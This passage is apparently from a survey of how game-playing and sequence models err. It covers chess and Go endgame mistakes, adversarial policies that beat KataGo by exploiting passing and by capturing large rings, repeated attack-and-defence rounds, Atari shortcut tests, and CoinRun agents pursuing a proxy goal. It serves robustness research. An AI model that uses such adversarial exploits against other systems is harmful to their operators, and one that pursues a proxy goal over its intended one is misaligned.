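Kong and colleagues suspect that self-play produces misleading training data. The value network learns from the final results of games, and a player in a lost position can still win if the opponent makes a mistake. Players went on to win from 14.4% of the lost positions in the standard agent's Connect Four games, and from 3.1% and 4.3% on the two Chomp boards. The network then learns to rate these positions as good. Poor evaluations lead the search to recommend worse moves, which the policy network also learns.

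The evidence for this explanation is mixed. With oracle supervision, the share rose to 17.4% in Connect Four even though the agent played better. The measure also counts only lost positions that the player went on to win. In a published game on the 10 × 11 board, the standard agent moved first, missed wins on moves 1 and 3, and lost. Training on that game would label both winning positions as lost, but the measure would count neither. Kong and colleagues say they have not isolated the cause.

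### Chess and Go endgames

Leela has had far more training, and in some endgames researchers can compare it with perfect play. An endgame tablebase stores the result of perfect play for every position with a given set of pieces, along with the best moves and often the distance to checkmate. Programs build it by working backwards from every checkmate position. Public tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) notes that even the world's best players make errors in such positions.

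Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on all three- and four-piece positions in which a wrong move could change the result. They counted only moves that did change it, by turning a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A strong Leela network made these mistakes in the four-piece endgames:

| Pieces besides the kings | Positions | Mistakes by the network alone | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
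|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

Overall, the network was wrong in 0.23% of these positions without search and in about one in 29,000 with it. A much weaker network from early in training was wrong in 10% of positions without search and 0.8% with it. With search, 400 simulations were enough for the strong network to play every three-piece endgame perfectly.

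Mistakes were more common in rare kinds of position. Only 3.4% of the queen-against-rook positions were draws, and the strong network on its own made mistakes in 2% of them, compared with 0.15% of the wins. One would expect this if rare positions contribute little to the training loss, but Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebase, not in Leela's training data.

Error rates also depend heavily on the version of the program. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested a later release of Leela, set to a rating of 2,850 to match Stockfish. Without search, Leela missed 173 of 18,081 wins with king and queen against king, an endgame in which the earlier strong network had made no mistakes. Its error rates in four-piece endgames ranged from 0.2% to 4.6%. With a bishop and knight against a pawn, it missed 3.4% of wins. Adding a 400-position search sharply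 reduced mistakes on the four sets of positions where it was tested.

More search does not always improve a program's play. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested the strongest open-source Go program on endgame puzzles that split into small independent areas, which a solver can analyse exactly. On 22 difficult problems, KataGo's strong network found a winning move 58% of the time without search and 74% with 100 visits. Its success rate rose further with more search but then began to fall. In one problem, it found a winning move with a small search but switched to a losing one after a longer search. In matches against the solver that started from won positions in an easier set of problems, KataGo kept the win 90.8% of the time.

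### Is a slower win a mistake?

An agent that earns the same reward for every win has no reason to prefer the shortest one. Garrido Merchán uses a standard that allows for this. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a move is optimal when

value before the move = −(opponent's value after the move)

Any move that keeps a win passes this test, however long the win takes. Haque and colleagues used essentially the same standard. The Connect Four oracle is stricter because it scores faster wins and slower losses higher, so some of the 21.5% of moves it counted against the standard agent may have been harmless.

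Kong and colleagues published one of the agent's games with a score for every move, which makes it possible to separate the two kinds of mistake. The oracle objected to eight of the 39 moves:

| Move | Player | Before the mistake | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Win | Loss |
| 3 | First | Loss | Faster loss |
| 4 | Second | Win | Slower win |
| 9 | First | Loss | Faster loss |
| 10 | Second | Win | Draw |
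| 11 | First | Draw | Loss |
| 14 | Second | Win | Draw |
| 22 | Second | Draw | Loss |

Five of the eight changed the result, so the agent's accuracy in this game was 79% by the strict standard and 87% by the lenient one. The objection therefore explains some, but not most, of the gap between strong and perfect play in this game. It does not apply to Nim or Chomp, because the oracle accepts any move that leaves an XOR or Grundy number of 0, and every other move from a won position gives the opponent a forced win.

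KataGo, too, can play well enough to win without playing the theoretically best move. In one set of 345 Go positions, with 100 visits, it always chose a move that was good enough for the best result, but it chose the move with the greatest local gain, which would be the solver's choice, in only 74% of them.

The lenient standard can also miss an agent's failure to win. An agent could preserve a winning chess position on every move but never make progress, so that the game ends in a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Haque and colleagues do not determine how often Leela would do this.

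### What an oracle cannot explain

A tablebase can show that a move is wrong but not why the agent chose it. To explain particular mistakes, Haque and colleagues had to look at Leela's policy and value outputs. In one position, the policy network gave a slightly higher probability to a queen move that only draws, but the value network rated the position after the winning move much higher, so a few simulations corrected the choice. In another, both networks favoured a king move that gave up the win, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a correct move. A tablebase would score the policy network's choice the same way in both cases. The networks' outputs still don't explain why the value network overrated the second position.

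An agent may also play imperfectly because of how its training data was produced. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a model that often reached the game's length limit without winning endgames in which it was ahead. To save computing time, its developers had used only a shallow search in the last part of very long games and left that part out of the main training data. A tablebase could have identified missed wins in the endgames it covers, but the developers had to examine how they had produced the data to find this gap.

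## Searching for positions that defeat superhuman Go programs

There is no way to look up the correct move for every Go position on the full 19 × 19 board, so researchers can't check a program's moves one by one as they have for Nim and some chess endgames. They can instead train an opponent to look for positions where the program goes wrong. They can't learn the total number of mistakes this way, and a failed search wouldn't prove there are none. But they don't have to guess in advance where the mistakes are, and the search can reach positions that almost never occur in ordinary games. The best-known search showed that KataGo can lose a large ring-shaped group of stones in situations that people handle easily.

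### Groups, liberties, eyes and ladders

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group with only one liberty left is in atari.

An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. A group with two eyes is alive, meaning the opponent can't capture it, because they can't fill either eye while the other is open. If two groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, the one with more liberties usually wins the race to capture the other.

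In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly puts a group in atari, and the defender adds a stone each time to gain a liberty. The stones form a zigzag across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures the group. But if one of the defender's stones already lies on the path, the group can escape. This stone, called a ladder breaker, can be most of the board away from where the ladder starts.

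A known algorithm counts the liberties of a group of any shape. It starts at one stone, moves to every connected stone of the same colour, and marks each stone and each adjacent empty point as it goes. When there is nothing left to mark, the number of marked empty points is the number of liberties. There is no comparably short procedure for deciding whether a group will survive, which can depend on a fight between several groups.

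### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary network solely to beat KataGo. It started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. In its tree search, the adversary used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore needed to run KataGo's network on positions of their choice, but they didn't use its weights.

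An adversary that plays randomly loses almost every game against KataGo and learns little from the results. The researchers therefore first trained the adversary against an early version from KataGo's training, then moved to stronger versions once it was winning often enough. After reaching the latest version, they gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary won by exploiting the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. KataGo without search often passed before removing such stones, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing while passing could still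 change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the repaired program, this time using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. The new adversary found a different weakness, which also worked against KataGo without the repair:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
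| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With ten million, it needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The extra search helps KataGo, but the adversary still won most games at ten million visits. The researchers played only 50 games at that level, so the adversary's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 58% and 84%.

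The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Its wins therefore suggest a particular weakness in KataGo, whereas a stronger program would win without revealing one. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits per move didn't help it, so it apparently doesn't win by reading further ahead.

### Capturing a ring

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicts with more than 99% confidence that it will win, and it often changes its prediction only one move before the capture.

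This helps explain why search is less effective here than in the forgotten chess puzzles, where Leela's value network could correct the policy network. KataGo's value network also misjudges the ring, so the search finds little sign of danger until it reaches positions very close to the capture.

Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But its search modeled these opponents as if they played like KataGo, so the figures understate how widespread the weakness is. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. The researcher won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would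 beat practically any opponent. The researcher also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

Other players have since used the attack against several programs, including FineArt and Sai. The weakness must cover a broad class of positions, because people could hardly exploit it if it required one exact sequence of moves.

### How a count can go wrong on a ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, has proposed an explanation based on how information moves through a convolutional network. Each layer computes new values for every point on the board from the 3 × 3 block of points around it, so information from further away has to pass from neighbour to neighbour over many layers. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) summarizes Wu's idea as the network using a local method to judge whether a group is alive, and this method not generalizing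 to larger groups.

One such method would count liberties by passing messages:

1. Each stone starts with the number of liberties next to it.
2. In every layer, it sends each neighbouring stone of its group a message. The message is its own number plus whatever its other neighbours last reported.
3. Its estimate for the whole group is its own number plus all the messages it is receiving.

(Two stones can share a liberty, which a real network would also have to handle, but the example below leaves this out.)

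If a group is shaped like a line or a branching tree, only one route connects any two stones. Information about each liberty then reaches each stone only once, so the count is exact as soon as the messages have crossed the group.

Now imagine eight stones in a ring, numbered clockwise. Stone 1 has two liberties, stone 5 has one, and the others have none, so the group has three liberties. If the ring is open between stones 8 and 1, stone 1 starts with 2 and eventually receives 1 from stone 5, by way of stones 4, 3 and 2. Its estimate is 3 and stays at 3 in all later layers. If the ring is closed, the messages keep circulating:

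| Layers | Arriving clockwise | Arriving anticlockwise | Stone 1's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 16 | 6 | 6 | 14 |

After four layers, information about the liberty next to stone 5 has reached stone 1 from both sides, so the count at stone 1 includes it twice. After eight layers, information about stone 1's own liberties has travelled around the ring and back, and they are counted again. Because of this overcounting, a group three moves from capture would appear to be in no immediate danger.

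The example uses a ring of eight stones only to keep the numbers small. Wu expects real networks to handle small rings, because a few layers are enough to recognize the whole shape and a ring of stones around a one-point eye is extremely common. For a large ring, a network would have to record where each liberty came from or which stones it had already counted, as the known algorithm does. That takes more of the network's capacity, and it barely reduces the training loss if large rings are rare enough.

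### Evidence for the counting hypothesis

Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he changed them so that the surrounding group no longer connected back to itself, but the stones inside stayed surrounded, the error consistently disappeared. It also didn't seem to matter whether the liberties were mostly outside the ring or shared with the group inside.

He estimated that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in less than 0.1% of ordinary games. When KataGo's training began to include more of them, its predictions for many such positions changed greatly within two months. He had seen the same misjudgement in four independently trained programs.

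These observations show that the ring itself matters and that training data was scarce, but not that the network adds up liberties the way the example does. Wu presented the mechanism as a hypothesis. He was more than 70% confident in the general idea that local message passing and scarce data are the main reasons, even if the details are wrong.

The details are doubtful for KataGo, because ordinary code counts each group's liberties and gives the result to the network as an input. The network wouldn't have to count liberties itself if it needed only that number. But Wu thinks strong networks track something closer to "fighting liberties", the number of moves the opponent would actually need to capture the group. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent first has to connect some stones, and the liberty count doesn't show this.

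The same double counting could affect eyes, which Wu considers better to investigate than liberties. In training games, groups with two or more eyes are almost always alive regardless of their surroundings. A network that counted part of an eye several times around a ring would therefore be very confident that the group was safe. Counting too many liberties has a less predictable effect, since even a group with many liberties can die if the groups around it are alive.

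In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes giving KataGo's network components that combine information from the whole board within a single layer, so the network is not purely local. These components made the program much stronger but evidently didn't remove the weakness.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, which determined whether the ring was complete. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. A version of KataGo with extra training on rings differed from the original in much the same channels, so they are probably involved in the misjudgement. The late difference is consistent with a count that first has to travel around a large group, but the comparison doesn't show what the channels compute.

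### Ladders and Leela Zero

Ladders also require information from distant parts of the board. Many Go programs, from the original AlphaGo to KataGo, use ordinary code to read ladders and give the network the result. But Leela Zero's only inputs are the stones on the board over the last eight turns and whose turn it is, so it has to learn about ladders and liberties by itself. Users have found positions in which it fails to recognize that a large group is in atari, or that a certain move would put the group in atari.

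In 2023, researchers investigated how Leela Zero recognizes ladder breakers. They generated 50 pairs of boards, with a breaker on only one board in each pair. The policy network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of about 40% without a breaker and 3% with one, so it had clearly learned something about breakers.

The network has 40 layers with 256 channels each. Using activation patching, the researchers copied a single channel's activations in the first five layers from the board with a breaker into the run without one. They measured the effect as

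effect = (patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)

where each term is the log probability of the ladder move. Patching channel 118 had an effect of 79.9%, which corresponds to a fall in probability from about 40% to just under 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%.

Information in Leela Zero can travel at most two points per layer in any direction. In one example, a breaker could not affect the ladder move before the fourth layer, and channel 118 distinguished the two boards almost as soon as it could. This suggests that the network has a real procedure for following the ladder's path. Ladders also suit local message passing better than rings do, because a ladder's path doesn't return to its starting point.

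But the researchers didn't work out how the network computes channel 118, and they tested only simple ladders running in one of the four possible directions. The network has a separate mechanism for each direction, although ladders follow the same rule in all four.

Ladders from real games are harder. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu (not David Wu) and colleagues trained two ten-block Go networks on human games. One was purely convolutional, while the other also had three transformer blocks, whose attention can connect distant points directly. They trained a probe on each network to predict whether the defender would escape from a ladder. On 166,500 test positions, the probe was right 59% of the time for the convolutional network and 80% for the mixed one. Half the ladders in the collection were escapes, but the test counted uncertain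 answers as wrong, so 59% isn't directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Adding rings to the training data

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded to the cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-made positions in which the attack was under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used only 32 visits per move.

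Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it began to win again. Tseng and colleagues did the same with later versions and also tested two other defences. The table shows how new adversaries performed against each defence:

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
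| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, found separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, found separately | 4,096 | 4% |
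| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring, the adversary creates a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to take one stone back but can't, because the superko rule forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. A group that the adversary had seemingly lost therefore survives.

KataGo's network has an input that marks moves that the superko rule forbids. Yet when Wu changed the rule in these positions, the network's predictions hardly changed. His best guess is that the network overgeneralizes from ordinary games, where similar shapes are fairly common and the rule almost never matters. If he is right, treating the gift as harmless is a heuristic that fails only when the moves come in a particular order. The error is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it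 corrects the misjudged rings.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The added positions protected KataGo from known attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried to cover more attacks by training KataGo and the adversary in turn. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the updated KataGo.

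After nine rounds, KataGo won most games against each of the earlier adversaries when it was allowed a little search. But the last adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, and training it took 26% as much computation as training KataGo.

The researchers also trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. Training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when KataGo used 4,096. The defence therefore made attacks harder when KataGo searched more, at least for an adversary trained in this way.

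The attacks in all nine rounds used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these differences minor, and the same defence works against every attack. KataGo had to learn to handle the attacks separately, so it probably learned more exceptions rather than the general rule for rings. This is an inference from its results, since the researchers didn't examine how its internal computation had changed.

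Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries also took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, if researchers can find those attacks with less computation.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he regards the underlying problem as unsolved. Fights between groups vary in how many liberties there are, which liberties are shared, how big the eyes are and how many groups take part. Any of these variations can be combined with a ring, so added examples will always leave some combinations out.

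### A Go program without convolutions

If convolutions were the cause, a network without them should evaluate rings correctly. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can pass information between any two points on the board in a single layer. They estimate that it reached the level of the best human players with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

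A retrained adversary beat the transformer in 78% of games, even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. The original adversary, trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 × 11.

This rules out the strong version of Wu's account, in which the weakness exists only because convolutions are local. A weaker version remains possible, because a transformer can use attention to pass counts between neighbouring stones without keeping track of which liberties it has already counted. Large rings would also be rare in its self-play games. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays an equally strong copy of itself may never explore certain strategies. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve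 the problem.

Results from Ju and colleagues suggest that a network's design still affects how vulnerable it is. They started games against the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained rings. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of these games and the mixed network lost 23.9%. But they did not retrain the adversary against the mixed network, and the other defences had also looked successful until researchers retrained the adversary.

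The mixed network's predictions for the rings were still poor. Both networks predicted who would own the points at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Always predicting 0, for "undecided", would give an error of about 1. So the mixed network was confidently wrong much less often than the convolutional one, but on average it was no more accurate than always predicting 0.

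Wu's more recent explanation in the interview depends less on the type of network. He says people are not entirely sure why the errors occur, but he attributes them to scarce data and to heuristics that work for ordinary groups but not for rings. For example, a common rule is that an eye is probably false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. A false eye won't help keep its group alive. But two eyes that look false can keep the whole group alive if the stones around them also connect the long way round, through a ring. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon.

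A transformer could learn this diagonal rule as easily as a convolutional network. The rule can't be the whole explanation because it makes a living ring look dead, whereas the adversary captures rings that KataGo evaluates as safe. Counting eyes or liberties more than once would instead make a vulnerable ring look safe.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo is still being developed. According to its training site, volunteers have contributed more than 95 million training games since November 2020, and the project added a very strong new network in April 2026. Later that year, KataGo also released transformer-based networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but gives no results for rings. These networks have probably also learned from the added ring positions, so the earlier transformer's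 78% loss rate may not apply to them.

Also in 2026, the leading human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in a match. An interview Lantz published in *Go Lives* describes it as the first match between the top human player and a program known to be superhuman. Shin began each game with a two-stone advantage and apparently didn't use the ring attack. The researcher who carried out that attack by hand in 2023 won after giving KataGo a nine-stone advantage.

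## Testing agents in altered versions of what they learned

The Go adversaries had to win within the rules, but a researcher who already suspects a particular shortcut can change the game so that the shortcut and the intended solution lead to different actions. For example, a single descending list is enough to separate the rule "report the last item" from the intended solution. This is harder with a game-playing agent, because the change must not make the game more difficult.

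### Atari games with one thing changed

Researchers usually train and test Atari agents on the same game, so a high score can't show whether an agent relies on a shortcut that always works in that game. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that alters the games. The games' source code isn't public, so the tool overwrites the console's memory while a game is running. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black.

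*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used the tool to test six kinds of agent that see only the screen. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games and had no practice on the altered ones. The table shows typical scores for two of them, PPO and IMPALA, which are named after their training methods.

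| Change to the game | PPO before | PPO after | IMPALA before | IMPALA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Freeway: cars stand still | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stop moving | 301 | 9 | 281 | 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
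| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 | 1,158 | 11,514 | 8,252 |

To compare games with different scoring, the researchers first subtract the score of random play in each version:

change = (altered score above random − original score above random) / original score above random

If random play scores about −20 in both versions of Pong, the PPO agent's lead over random play falls from 38 points to 5, or by 87%, while IMPALA's falls by only 10%. But across 15 games with one alteration each, IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10, and the other screen-based agents generally did worse.

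About 130 people played the same 15 pairs of games, with at least eight people per game. Each person practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. Average scores rose in 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, which added police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. Everyone played the altered version last, so practice may explain some of the gains, but it probably can't explain why people improved in games where most agents' scores dropped sharply.

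Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive information about objects instead of the raw screen. Colour changes hardly affected these agents. With the red boxer, two versions that received only the outlines or positions of objects scored 80 and 96, compared with −1 for the ordinary PPO agent. But both scored 0 in Freeway when the cars stood still. The most robust agents chose their moves with small decision trees based on object properties, and their performance dropped by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Information about objects evidently removes shortcuts based on colour, but an agent can still rely on how the objects usually behave.

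### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the agent moves its paddle up or down to meet the ball. The reliable method is to follow the ball. But the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the height of the opponent's paddle is also a good guide to the ball's height.

Earlier work found that agents could no longer catch the ball when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved. HackAtari makes a narrower change, in which the opponent plays normally until it returns the ball, then stands still until the agent has hit the ball back. The ball moves as before, so an agent that follows it should have no trouble.

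In the 2024 study, the score of PPO agents fell from 16.0 to −12.6 in the altered version, on a scale from −21 to 21. PPO agents that trained on the altered version reached 18.1, so it is not too hard to learn. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence a network's output, would not have exposed the problem, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests sensible play.

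This is strong evidence that the agents depend on the opponent's movement, but weaker evidence that they use its paddle as a substitute for the ball. A motionless opponent is also unfamiliar, and might disrupt the network in some other way. A more direct test would put the opponent's paddle at a height that doesn't match the ball's and check whether the agent's paddle followed it.

The shortcut is not inevitable either. IMPALA lost only three points in the 2025 study, so it must have relied on the opponent much less. In the 2024 study, a handful of people averaged −13.7 in the original game and −12.2 in the altered one, so the PPO agents ended up playing about as well as the people did. The change in score therefore matters as well as its level.

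### A wrong goal or a faulty method

An agent can fail an altered game because it has a poor method for reaching the right goal, or because it is good at reaching a different one. The best-known example of a wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

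Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent remains capable but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or does nothing useful. The difference matters for safety because a competent agent can use its skills to reach a bad outcome, rather than causing harm only by accident as an incompetent one would.

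The score alone does not separate the two, and it can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by chance. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, found that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

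Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test. It asks whether an agent's route is more probable if the agent is heading for some goal, whichever it may be, or if it is following a fixed set of reactions. A low reward together with a goal-directed route counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, they calculated the negative logarithm of each probability, so that a lower number means a better explanation:

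| Behaviour after the change | Heading for some goal | Fixed reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 |
| Gets stuck | 72 | 69 |

The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. For CoinRun, the researchers instead altered the environment again to narrow down the goal. The agent might have learned to move right, or to reach the wall that always stood beside the coin. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest value just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

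The original training could not have corrected this, because moving right and fetching the coin always earned the same reward. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

The Pong agent is harder to classify. It may have the right goal, returning the ball, but a faulty way of locating it. Or it may have learned to keep its paddle level with the opponent's, as Delfosse and colleagues describe it. It would miss the ball when the opponent stands still in either case. The Sokoban network that failed on larger levels more clearly had a faulty method, since its plans still led towards the targets but faded over long distances.

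In the game Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo but also earns points for punching monkeys, and agents learn to concentrate on the monkeys. Removing the monkeys removes that source of points. Another possibility, then, is that the agent's goal matched the score it trained on quite well, but the score described the task poorly.

### Taxi routes with forced detours

Models that predict sequences can be tested in a similar way. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southeast". The models never saw a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some variation, and a third from random walks.

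Between 96% and 99% of the routes they produced for new pairs of places were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible. The researchers then forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with the legal turn it considered least likely, while making sure that the destination stayed within reach. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid:

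| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with variation | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of the routes failed. The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, and the chance that a route of that length includes at least one detour is 1 − 0.99³⁸, or about 32%. A single forced turn was therefore apparently enough to ruin most of the routes that had one. A navigation program with a map would calculate a new route.

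Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Even for the random-walk model, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. They concluded that the models had not recovered the map of the city.

For the random-walk model, that conclusion now looks wrong. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least 90% of the time. They then edited the activations to "move" the taxi to a different intersection, one turn away from its destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the correct turn for the new location. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of trials when they inserted random intersections.

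The model made errors because it sometimes misrepresented the taxi's location on this map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, and the signal for the current one weakens when the taxi has made many turns but is still far from its destination. Detours create such situations, which almost never occur in training. Another intersection's pattern can then dominate and favour a turn that doesn't exist at the taxi's real location. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct signal, success on the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the routes still failed.

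The models trained on shortest routes do have poor maps. Beckmann and colleagues could identify the taxi's location with the same reliability at only 12.7% of intersections in one model and 17.1% in the other. Both models still represented the direction of the destination and used it to choose turns. The detour test therefore exposed two different faults, a missing map and unreliable tracking of position, but its results could not distinguish between them.

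### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, changed the task instead of the environment. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. On new systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be exact). They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. A model that already used Newton's law should need few examples to learn this, because it would already be calculating the force.

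Its force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find out which law the predictions followed. Newton's law says that

force ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

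Vafa and colleagues interpret this as a collection of task-specific heuristics. They saw something similar in Othello, where models that had to report the board often made errors that left the legal moves unchanged. But the absence of Newton's law does not show that the model predicts orbits by heuristics. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse. A model could fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continue along it, which would be a correct method for every system in the data.

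In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this method in transformers they trained. They first identified a problem with the original model, which received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols and never learned their order precisely. Their models received coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added in training. When a model could see 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could see only two, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the dimensions.

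The reversal makes sense, because two positions are too few to determine an ellipse but enough for a step-by-step calculation:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

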